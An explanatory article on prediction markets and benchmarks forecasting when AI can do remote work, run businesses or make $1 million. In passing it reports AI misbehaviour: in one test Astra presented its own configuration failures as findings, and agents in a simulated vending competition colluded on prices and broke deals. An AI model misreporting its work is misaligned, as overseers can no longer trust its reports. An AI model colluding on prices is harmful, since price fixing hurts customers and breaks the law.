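Questions about every task and every occupation include physical work such as surgery and truck driving. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have bet on questions limited to work people do at a computer. The narrowest covers tasks that take ten minutes, and the broadest covers every remote job that a machine can legally do.

### Any ten-minute computer task

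In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo predicted on Twitter that before 2026, large AI models would be able to beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. Traders bet on his prediction in the Manifold market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* (LLMs are large language models). The market's implied probability was 25% on January 10, 2025, when 88 people had traded, and had fallen to 14% by August 17. The market resolved NO on January 17, 2026, after 100 people had traded.

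The market's creator planned to ask for counterexamples in January 2026 and to judge each one personally. A counterexample was a task that a typical worker could do in ten minutes and that the best available model could not do as well. Any Manifold user counted as a typical worker unless they had a skill that the creator would not expect in more than 10% of users. The creator promised 48 hours of discussion before resolving the market, and did not trade in it. Only public models were likely to count, so the market could have resolved NO even if a lab had privately built a model that proved Ngo right.

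One trader had just spent five to ten minutes adding an auto-save feature to a table in his company's software. He claimed that no current model could have done this, because it took specific knowledge of the company's code. Even with the code uploaded, he said, GPT-4 would have failed on its own. Someone, apparently the creator, replied that such a task would count. This made the question harder for AI than "ten minutes" suggests, because an employee's quick fix may depend on months of familiarity with the company's systems.

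The word "any" made the standard even harder to meet. Suppose a model can match people on 99% of ten-minute tasks, and Manifold users submit 100 tasks at random. The chance that the model falls short on at least one is 63%. Users would look for tasks it can't do, so the actual chance would be higher. A trader who put the market's probability at about 15% similarly argued that METR's tests measured how models did on average, while this market depended on the worst case.

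The answer can therefore be NO even if AI is better than people at nearly every short task. Replacing "any" with "most" can change the answer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asks whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and answers "almost" for Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model from late 2026.

Traders on the market page argued about the wording but did not dispute the outcome. One asked whether tasks on websites that block bots would count, and another asked how much work could go into writing the model's instructions. Near the end, a trader said that the result did not feel close.

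A smaller market, Manifold's *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks*, kept Ngo's requirement that AI beat "any human". A trader objected that this is impossible for some tasks. For example, a White House aide would beat any model, however intelligent, at typing a best guess of the US president's current location.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. According to the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team collected 550 projects from freelancers on the job site Upwork and kept 240. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5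 hours and cost $200.

The projects include 3D models, floor plans, videos, sound effects and web apps. The team left out projects that require physical labor, direct contact with the client or a long wait to see whether the work succeeded. An agent can therefore do well on the index without being able to take part in a meeting or calm an angry customer.

Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with a professional's and vote on whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree on 95% of them. The figure is therefore little evidence of how consistently evaluators judge borderline work, and that consistency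 will matter more as scores rise.

At launch, the best agent, Manus, automated six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, the highest published score. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that evaluators had judged by then.

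Scale Labs publishes no margin of error. If the 240 projects are a random sample of similar work, 15.8% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 20%. The rise since launch is far too large to be sampling error.

Some of the rise probably comes from better testing conditions. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. The newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications. A separate critic agent also reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety changed the models and the conditions together, so it's impossible to tell from the scores how much of the rise came from each.

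#### Why people still do the judging

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, whose projects human evaluators had passed 3.3% of the time. The judge passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did.

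One architecture project helps explain the error. The client wanted photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which a professional would produce from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude, untextured 3D model. To notice the problem, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and current agents are bad at using such programs. The new scores also don't mean that Fable 5's typical work is nearly good enough. The Center shows three of Fable 5's projects and concedes that a client wouldn't accept any of them as finished.

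Agents' success on the index does not fall as projects take people longer. Agents can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, so it fits the index poorly. A forecaster can't infer from a 16-hour horizon on software tasks, for example, that AI can do most 11-hour freelance projects.

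### Betting on the index

Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31* copies a question from AI Digest's 2026 survey. On February 7, 2026, when the best score was still below 5%, 20 traders had produced these prices, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

| Best score at the end of 2026 | Price |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 6% |
| 10% to under 20% | 20% |
| 20% to under 30% | 24% |
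| 30% to under 40% | 18% |
| 40% to under 50% | 11% |
| 50% or more | 22% |

The median was about 30%, so traders expected the best score to rise at least sixfold within eleven months. Fable 5's result put the score in the second row by mid-year. The odds of success rose about sevenfold from launch to Fable 5. If they kept rising at that pace, the best score would be a little under 50% at the end of 2026 and reach 80% around mid-2027. But this extrapolation uses only two data points, and the testing conditions changed between them.

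The final score also depends on which models the evaluators have time to judge. The rules let the resolver include a model released in 2026 even if it is evaluated after the year ends.

A rule about cost could matter more. An AI system's computing may not cost more than the wages of people doing the same work. For a system that completes 15.8% of the projects, the rules calculate the total allowance by adding up the human prices of the cheapest 15.8%, then adding the highest of those prices once for each project the system fails. The average allowance per project is therefore slightly below that highest price.

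Scale Labs gives a median price of $200 and a mean of $632.60. If prices follow a log-normal distribution, as prices often do, the 15.8% point is about $44. This allowance grows with the success rate, because a system that completes more projects also gets credit for more expensive ones. Fable 5 could spend up to $150. It may have spent much less on average, but if it averaged more than about $44, a strict reading of the rules would exclude the highest published score. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has the final say.

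Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* has no cost rule. On March 25, 2026, its prices were 9% for 2026, 65% for 2027 and 19% for 2028. Only seven people had traded, and the price for 2025 was still 2%, although that year had ended with the best score far below 80%.

### From finished projects to a job

Even a score of 80% would not mean that AI could replace an employee. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to track real usefulness, but they consider its tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can do a whole profession. In a freelance project, somebody has already decided what the client needs and gathered the files.

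Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested agents on three pieces of his own work in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). All three attempts failed. He then forecast when AI would succeed at each on its first try:

- Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model: 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027.
- Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments from colleagues: 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by around the start of 2029.
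- Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites: 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028.

The last task usually takes Ho two hours and is mostly copying and formatting. One agent invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. An employer has to supervise such an agent even if it usually does the job correctly.

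Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks. He would move to work that AI still does badly, and that work is hard to list in advance. For example, if an AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast, the human host would still be useful for asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He argues that people who reduce a job to one task, and then forecast when AI will do that task, tend to predict automation too early.

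Later tests with stronger models support him. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models a set of Epoch's regular tasks and graded the results by the standards they apply to staff. The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

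The team had dropped a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In a further test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard. A research organisation's work is unusually open-ended, so AI may be closer to replacing people in more routine remote jobs.

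### Drop-in workers and all remote jobs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the blogger chrisspoke's summary, a company would onboard the AI like a new hire, and the AI would use the company's chat and other software and work independently on large projects for weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) runs the Manifold market *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* The market's wording is far more permissive than that of another Manifold market, *Will AI automate all remote jobs*.

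| | Drop-in remote worker | All remote jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What AI must do | Roughly match the worker in the essay | Every remote job that does not legally need a human |
| Availability | Use inside one company is enough | Commercially available and deployed at scale |
| Judge | Aschenbrenner, otherwise Mowshowitz | None named |
| Deadline | December 24, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Price | 61% (December 16, 2024) | 6% (September 13, 2025) |
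| Traders | 187 | 19 |

The drop-in market had stood at 54% on Manifold in September 2024 and 63% that November. All these prices predate the Remote Labor Index, so traders could not take its scores into account.

Wording can't explain the whole gap between 61% and 6%, since the deadlines are almost a year apart and the prices come from different dates and different traders. But strict wording can lower a probability a lot, because the chances of meeting each condition multiply. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a drop-in worker exists by January 2027. If it exists, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI can also do every other remote job, however obscure. If it can, suppose there is a 10% chance that companies have already deployed it everywhere. The chance of all three is then 0.5%.

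The drop-in market requires only a demonstration that becomes public knowledge. The all-remote-jobs market appears to require adoption, but its rules are unclear. It resolves YES if human workers are "no longer needed" and NO if jobs "still require human involvement". A trader asked what would happen if machines could do all the work but companies had not yet deployed them. The workers would no longer be needed, but the condition about deployment at scale would not be met, so neither rule would clearly apply.

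The choice of judge can affect a market's price even when the event stays the same. One trader noted that Aschenbrenner has a modest incentive to confirm his own prediction, and asked how forecasts would change if Mowshowitz decided alone. A trader who expected YES said he would lower his estimate from about 60% to perhaps 50%. This is only one person's answer, but it suggests that the price partly reflected how traders expected Aschenbrenner to rule.

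Adoption can look likely when a forecasting question is about workers who keep their jobs and delegate tasks to AI, rather than about AI doing the whole job. In Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024), 20 forecasters estimated that 84% of these workers will hand AI a task of more than an hour at least three times a week in 2030.

The all-remote-jobs market will almost certainly resolve NO. Businesses still hire freelancers for remote work, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, describes shifting demand and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Both companies have an interest in that finding, but a single remote job that still needs a person is enough for NO. The drop-in market is much less certain because it has a year left and requires only rough similarity. Epoch's results suggest that no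 public model qualifies yet.

### What play money and thin trading do to a price

Manifold gives new users Ṁ1,000 in its play currency, mana, so they lose no real money on a careless bet. The most successful trader in the Ngo market made Ṁ1,985, about twice that starting amount, which is a small reward for hours of research.

In a thin market, one person can also keep the price from moving. During the Ngo market, a trader offered to bet Ṁ1,250 on YES at 15%, enough for about 8,300 shares at Ṁ0.15 each. Because each share could pay Ṁ1, traders betting NO would have had to stake the other Ṁ0.85 per share, or about Ṁ7,100 in total, to push the price below 15%. A newcomer who was sure the answer was NO could have supplied only a seventh of that.

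Prices also go stale. The all-remote-jobs market on Manifold stood at 6% in May, July and September 2025, with the same 19 traders throughout. The chance of such a sweeping change should fall as the deadline approaches without it, so the unchanged price more likely means that nobody traded than that traders weighed four months of news and kept the same estimate.

Low prices are especially unreliable because traders earn so little by correcting them. In September 2025, a trader who was certain that some remote jobs would still need people could have staked Ṁ94 to win Ṁ6 almost sixteen months later, a return of about 5% a year. The price could therefore be 6% even if everyone in the market believed the event was practically impossible. The 2% still on 2025 in the 80% market has the same explanation, except that the wait could last until 2030.

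Real money wouldn't remove this cost of waiting. Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* points to another obstacle: few firms yet want to use such markets to insure against AI's effects on labor. That leaves mostly speculators, who have little reason to enter a market where hardly anyone is trading.

The number of participants is a rough guide to which prices deserve attention. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives the site's median as 27 forecasters per question in October 2026 and calls a question well populated if it has 60 or more. By that standard, the Ngo and drop-in markets are well populated, while the index market, with 20 traders, and the all-remote-jobs market, with 19, fall below the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a political question on which several thousand people had bet $6 million. Alexander thinks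 its price was probably about as accurate as existing knowledge allowed, though he doesn't present this as a measured result.

Only one market on these remote-work questions, the Ngo market, has resolved, and it resolved NO. Its 25% price in January 2025 has a Brier score of 0.06, and its 14% price in August has a score of 0.02. Both scores are good, but they are weak evidence of skill. A NO would have been only 1.3 times as likely if the true chance in January was 1% rather than 25%, so the outcome barely helps distinguish a well-judged price from one that was far too high. The index market will be a more informative test, because its traders spread their bets over nine ranges and can be wrong in either direction.

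## Running a business and making a million dollars

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI system gets only some money and a target, and has to decide for itself what work to do. Fortune (2023) describes the version in his book *The Coming Wave*. The system starts with $100,000, invents a product, plans an online business, finds a manufacturer and lists the item for sale. It passes if it turns the money into $1 million.

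In a magazine article that July, Suleyman condensed the test into a single instruction, which was to start with $100,000 and "make $1 million on a retail web platform" within a few months. He also predicted that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*. Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million* (2024) opened that April for forecasts on whether AI will carry out the instruction before January 1, 2030.

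### What counts as making a million

"Make $1 million" has at least three meanings for an agent that starts with $100,000. The agent might sell $1 million of goods after spending $1.05 million on stock and advertising, losing $50,000. It might finish with $1 million in the bank, a profit of $900,000. Or it might earn a profit of $1 million and finish with $1.1 million. Press accounts of the proposal differ. Fortune describes turning $100,000 into $1 million, while The Decoder describes a $1 million profit.

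Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, a market on the same test, has detailed rules. They don't bind Metaculus, so the two questions could resolve differently, but they cover the points that any version has to settle:

- **Profit.** The system must make a net income of at least $1 million on a retail web platform within 12 months, starting from at most $100,000.
- **Human help.** The AI may hire people or use volunteers, but it must make the final decisions. If it employs a designer, it has to decide for itself whether the design is good enough, or approve another way of deciding, such as a poll. The system's owners may do whatever the law requires a human to do.
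- **Proof.** A credible news article, research paper, company blog post or similar source must describe the result by August 2026.

Manifold's rule on human help is stricter than Suleyman's description of the test, which the market page quotes. He expected a person to open the bank account and sign contracts, and also to "approve various points". An agent that needs permission for each purchase might therefore pass his test but fail Manifold's.

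The rules on time and proof are looser. An agent that reinvests everything has to grow its money by about 22% a month to make $1 million in a year, or about 122% a month to do it in three. A company blog post is weak proof because the company selling the agent may have written it, and the rules don't require audited accounts.

Suleyman has since changed the wording and now asks whether an agent can "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million, as Agarwal (2026) reports in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. This version adds a legal condition but doesn't mention a retail platform, so an agent could try to pass by trading shares.

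### The forecasts

The forecast on the Metaculus question, written by the user Spirit59, has hardly moved. In autumn 2024, 57 forecasters gave a 13% chance. The community prediction was 17.8% in July 2025, with 58 forecasters, and back at 13% that November, with 64.

The spread of opinion changed more than the median. When the Metaculus question had 57 forecasters, the median was 16.3% and the middle half of forecasts ran from 3% to 30%. By July 2025, the middle half ran from 8% to 61%. Only one more person had joined, so the change must come mostly from people revising their forecasts and from the extra weight Metaculus gives to recent ones. Different views of how fast AI is improving can't fully explain a range that wide. Some forecasters probably expected lenient judges, or thought that somebody would succeed if enough people tried.

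Manifold's market stood at 15% in April 2025, but only 11 people had traded, which is too few for the price to mean much.

### Simulated vending machines

The company Andon Labs has produced most of the direct evidence on whether AI agents can run a business. Its founders' first test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gave an agent a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged it $2 a day. The agent had to research products, order them from suppliers by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula based on prices, weather and the day of the week determined sales. A second AI agent did the physical work, so no person helped.

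Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The score was the agent's cash plus its unsold stock, valued at the wholesale price.

| | Mean final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Sonnet's average combines very different results from five runs with the same starting money and market. Only three runs ended above $500, and those three must have averaged about $3,370, given the mean and the minimum. In the shortest run, the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee.

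Whether the agents made a profit also depended on how profit was defined. In Sonnet's best run, the agent kept ordering new products instead of using what it had in storage, so much of its wealth was unsold stock. Only one of the ten Sonnet and o3-mini runs finished with more cash than it started with.

The second version of the test counts only cash. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in that year. In a competitive version in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That balance is not directly comparable with the $63,000 because the rival machines shared customers. The agents also coordinated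 prices by email until GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum it had proposed. Price fixing between competing shops is generally illegal, so Suleyman's condition that the money be made "legally" is important.

Running a more complex simulated business remains hard for recent models. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) put one agent in charge of 20 machines for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan (a little under $6,000), a shared warehouse and a charge for each visit to a machine. Four of the five agents earned less than a simple program that followed fixed stock-control rules. Dividing returns by the cost of running each model also changed the ranking.

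AutoVend's demand comes from a real vending company's sales records, which makes it more realistic than a formula that a language model made up. But its designers chose how strongly customers react to prices without checking this against data, so the result is better evidence about managing stock than about setting prices.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tested an agent on real customers. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment.

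Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Anthropic thought better instructions and tools could fix many of these failures.

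To test that in the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it a customer database, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. Anthropic also required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and the business expanded to machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Because the model, tools and procedures all changed, nobody can say how much each contributed, though Anthropic considers the procedures among the most effective changes.

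Anthropic also put Claudius under an AI chief executive named "Seymour Cash". Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash's management.

People still delivered and shelved the goods. They also approved purchases, because Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no way to pay by itself, and stepped in when it was about to make a serious mistake. One employee stopped it from signing a contract that would have broken a 1958 US law against trading onion futures. Another pointed out that its offer of $10 an hour to a security guard was below California's minimum wage.

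The improved shop was still easy to exploit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try a machine in their newsroom, and it went bankrupt after they talked it into giving away its whole inventory. An online seller with $100,000 would attract people with much stronger motives to exploit it than the reporters had.

These businesses were also tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 from seven machines, before costs. But a machine in an office can't sell much more than the people there want to buy, so low sales don't show that an agent would fail at selling through a website that anyone can visit.

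### A shop with $100,000

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna a budget of $100,000, the same amount as in Suleyman's test. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive. Luna chooses the products, sets the prices and schedules the staff.

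After about five months, just over $60,000 of the budget was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, or around $130 a day. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that Luna had calculated the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Pricing may be part of the problem, since Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

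The shop's loss is probably larger than the $40,000 fall in its budget. If $20,000 came in over the same period, the shop spent about $60,000. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 for five months, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of Claude. Those two costs would leave only $2,500 of the $60,000 for five months of wages, stock and decoration, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs from other funds. A judge of the $1 million question would have to decide whether such costs count, since an agent could otherwise report a profit simply because its owner paid for the computing.

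Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs describes its shops and cafés as having no human "decision-makers". Luna interviewed job applicants and hired painters, whom it instructed by phone. But Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, obtained the permits, and legally employs the staff. It also handles personnel matters and has intervened several times because Luna did not reliably follow labor law. Attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

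The lease and the permits fit Manifold's exception for actions that legally require a person. The interventions over labor law are harder to excuse, because obeying the law is part of running a shop. Dismissing staff raises the same problem. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the lateness policy it had written.

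The staff at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm catch some of the AI agent's errors. Willison (2026) relays an example in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The agent ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas said the eggs would probably explode.

An online shop would avoid rent and most wages, so Andon Market's losses don't rule out success on the web. But they do suggest that the agent's commercial judgment, which an online shop would need equally, was still poor in 2026. Suleyman's two-year prediction was about half right. Agents were selling products by mid-2025, but people supplied and checked much of the work.

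### An AI chief executive and a company of one

Luna already runs a business openly. A second Metaculus question, *When will the first company with a market cap above the given* (will_aldred, 2024), adds a minimum size. It asks when a company worth more than $1 billion, and one worth more than $1 trillion, will be "openly run by an AI CEO". In September 2025, the 18 people who had answered put the first at August 2050 and the second at June 2065.

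Metaculus has also shown a single date for this question without naming the threshold. The date was January 2082 in October 2024, July 2057 in December 2024 and August 2053 in July 2025. The first date may refer to the trillion-dollar company and the other two to the billion-dollar one, so the apparent shift of more than 28 years is poor evidence that forecasters became more optimistic.

The December 2024 forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first company with a market cap above the given* was widely spread. The middle half of the probability ran from 2034 to 2091, and 21% was on dates after 2100. About 7% was on dates before January 2025, which was at most a few weeks away. Some forecasters must have either thought that a company already qualified or failed to update an old forecast.

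The word "openly" means that a company whose human chief executive follows an AI system's advice on everything wouldn't count unless it said so. A company might also count if it gave an AI the title for publicity while its managers made the decisions. Legal control is also an obstacle, because company law in many places requires directors to be human, and a human board can overrule or dismiss its chief executive.

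An AI wouldn't have to build a billion-dollar company to run one, because an existing firm could appoint it now. The scale is therefore less of an obstacle than it may seem. Unlike the $1 million test, which is about making money, this question depends largely on what boards, regulators and shareholders will accept.

Manifold's *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* counts the people on a company's payroll and sets no condition on its chief executive. One commenter suggested that Yearn Finance, a cryptocurrency project, came close in 2021, because one developer had launched it and its market value reached $3 billion. If so, a one-person company can become that valuable without an AI agent. Another commenter asked what happens if the first such company has no people at all, and a third replied that an owner who isn't on the payroll wouldn't matter.

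A company's payroll is a poor measure of how much it relies on human work. Andon Market's attendants work for Andon Labs, so a company with the same arrangement could have no employees even though people opened its shop every morning. A billion-dollar company could likewise rely on many contractors while having no employees.

### One success among many attempts

Once everyone agrees on the accounting rules, a bank statement and a list of costs are enough to show whether an agent made a million dollars, so no expert panel has to grade the work. But whether any agent reaches the target also depends on luck, including whether a product becomes fashionable, and above all on how many agents tried.

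Suppose that an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million, because it is a poor seller but might stumble on a popular toy. If 1,000 people each fund one such agent, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The 1,000 owners would together have staked $100 million to produce perhaps one winner. The winner's owner could truthfully publish its accounts, and few of the other 999 owners would publish their results. Under rules like Manifold's, the question would resolve YES.

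A reported success can provide almost no evidence that an agent is good if the developer hides how many attempts it made. For example, a new agent might be either good, with a 30% chance of success on each attempt, or poor, with a 1% chance. If its developer announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, that result is 30 times as likely with a good agent as with a poor one. If the developer instead makes 200 attempts and reports a success without disclosing the failures, a good agent would almost certainly lead to such a report, but a poor one would do so 87% of the time, so the report is only 1.15 times as likely with a good agent.

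Gambling makes the problem worse, because an agent can turn a small stake into a large sum without skill. On a prediction market with fair prices and no fees, an agent could spend $100,000 on contracts at 10 cents each and have a 10% chance of receiving $1 million. If 22 agents each made such a bet on unrelated events, there would be a 90% chance that at least one would win. Limiting the test to a retail platform rules out gambling, but Suleyman's 2026 wording allows it.

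Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* requires an agent to start with no more than $100 and an instruction as vague as "go and earn money". To limit the role of luck, it excludes financial trading and any activity, such as betting, in which it is easy to deploy many agents and have a few win at random. This removes the most obvious games of chance, but retail also involves luck. Hundreds of agents could each open a shop selling a different novelty, and a few might pass $10,000 by chance. The market's price was 11% in December 2025.

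A large enough gain is harder to explain by luck. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports a start-up founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. At fair prices, the chance of doing that by luck is at most 1 in 57,000, so a lucky success would be likely only after tens of thousands of attempts. Alexander believes the founder, but the claim is unverified and is about trading, not running a business.

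The number of attempts at running businesses is likely to grow. *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집…"사업, AI에 맡겨보실래요?* (유, 2026) reports that Andon Labs opened a waiting list in November 2026 for owners who want to hand their business to its agents. More attempts raise the chance that the Metaculus question resolves positively, because one success anywhere before 2030 could be enough. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, about 140 attempts would justify the 13% forecast, even though nobody would sensibly trust such an agent with $100,000.

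## Coding and computer-use benchmarks in yearly forecasting surveys

A benchmark score averages results over many tasks, so one lucky success barely changes it, whereas a single lucky agent could settle the question about making a million dollars. Forecasters can also find out within a year whether they were right. AI Digest built its forecasting surveys for 2025 and 2026 largely around such scores. The 2025 respondents' forecasts were fairly close on most of the agent benchmarks. But OpenAI later found serious faults in the best known of these, SWE-bench Verified, so it is unclear how much ability its scores reflect.

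### Who answered in 2025, and about what

The first survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 participants (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X, so most of them probably already followed AI closely. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less.

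Half the respondents to AI Digest's survey expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts the same winter gave a 50% chance of it by 2042. Part of the difference may come from the definition, because AI Digest asked about "every cognitive task", which leaves out physical work.

Four of the survey's five benchmarks test agents:

- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real faults and requests from popular Python projects. The agent gets the code and a description of the issue, and edits the code. Automatic tests then check the result.
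- OSWorld: 369 everyday computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. Computer science students completed 72.4% of them.
- RE-Bench: seven open-ended machine learning problems from METR, such as making a piece of code run faster. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a better solution scores above 1.
- Cybench: 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.

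For each benchmark, respondents forecast the best score by December 31, 2025. The rules on repeated attempts differed between benchmarks. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but AI Digest did not count that score because it was the best of five attempts. A programmer fixing a real bug has no hidden tests for identifying which of five attempts works. On RE-Bench, AI Digest accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 0.61, based on the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each problem, because the run cost less than paying people for the same result.

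Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 forecast before the o3 announcement and 275 after it. The later group was generally more optimistic. The published medians combine both groups.

### How close the forecasts came

The starting scores below are those respondents saw before the o3 announcement. The last column covers only respondents who gave an 80% range, meaning a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

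| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Miss | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high | 87% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low | 86% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 70% |

A forecast of no change would have missed by 26 points on SWE-bench Verified, 48 on OSWorld, 47 on Cybench and 0.53 on RE-Bench. The median forecast was much closer on all four. Its largest miss, on Cybench, was less than half the no-change miss.

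The RE-Bench forecast was very close to the reported score of 1.13, but that score comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems the question covered. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximums for the seven problems. Epoch AI suspects they had not considered this limit.

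On OSWorld, Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. The corrected figure is almost identical to the students' 72.4%, but the students worked on the original tasks. OSWorld's developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The year-end score therefore came from a somewhat different test from the one respondents had read about.

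AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had forecast the same 27-point gain from 45%, their median would have been 72%, and their error would have been half as large. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasts may also have been low because many respondents thought labs would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

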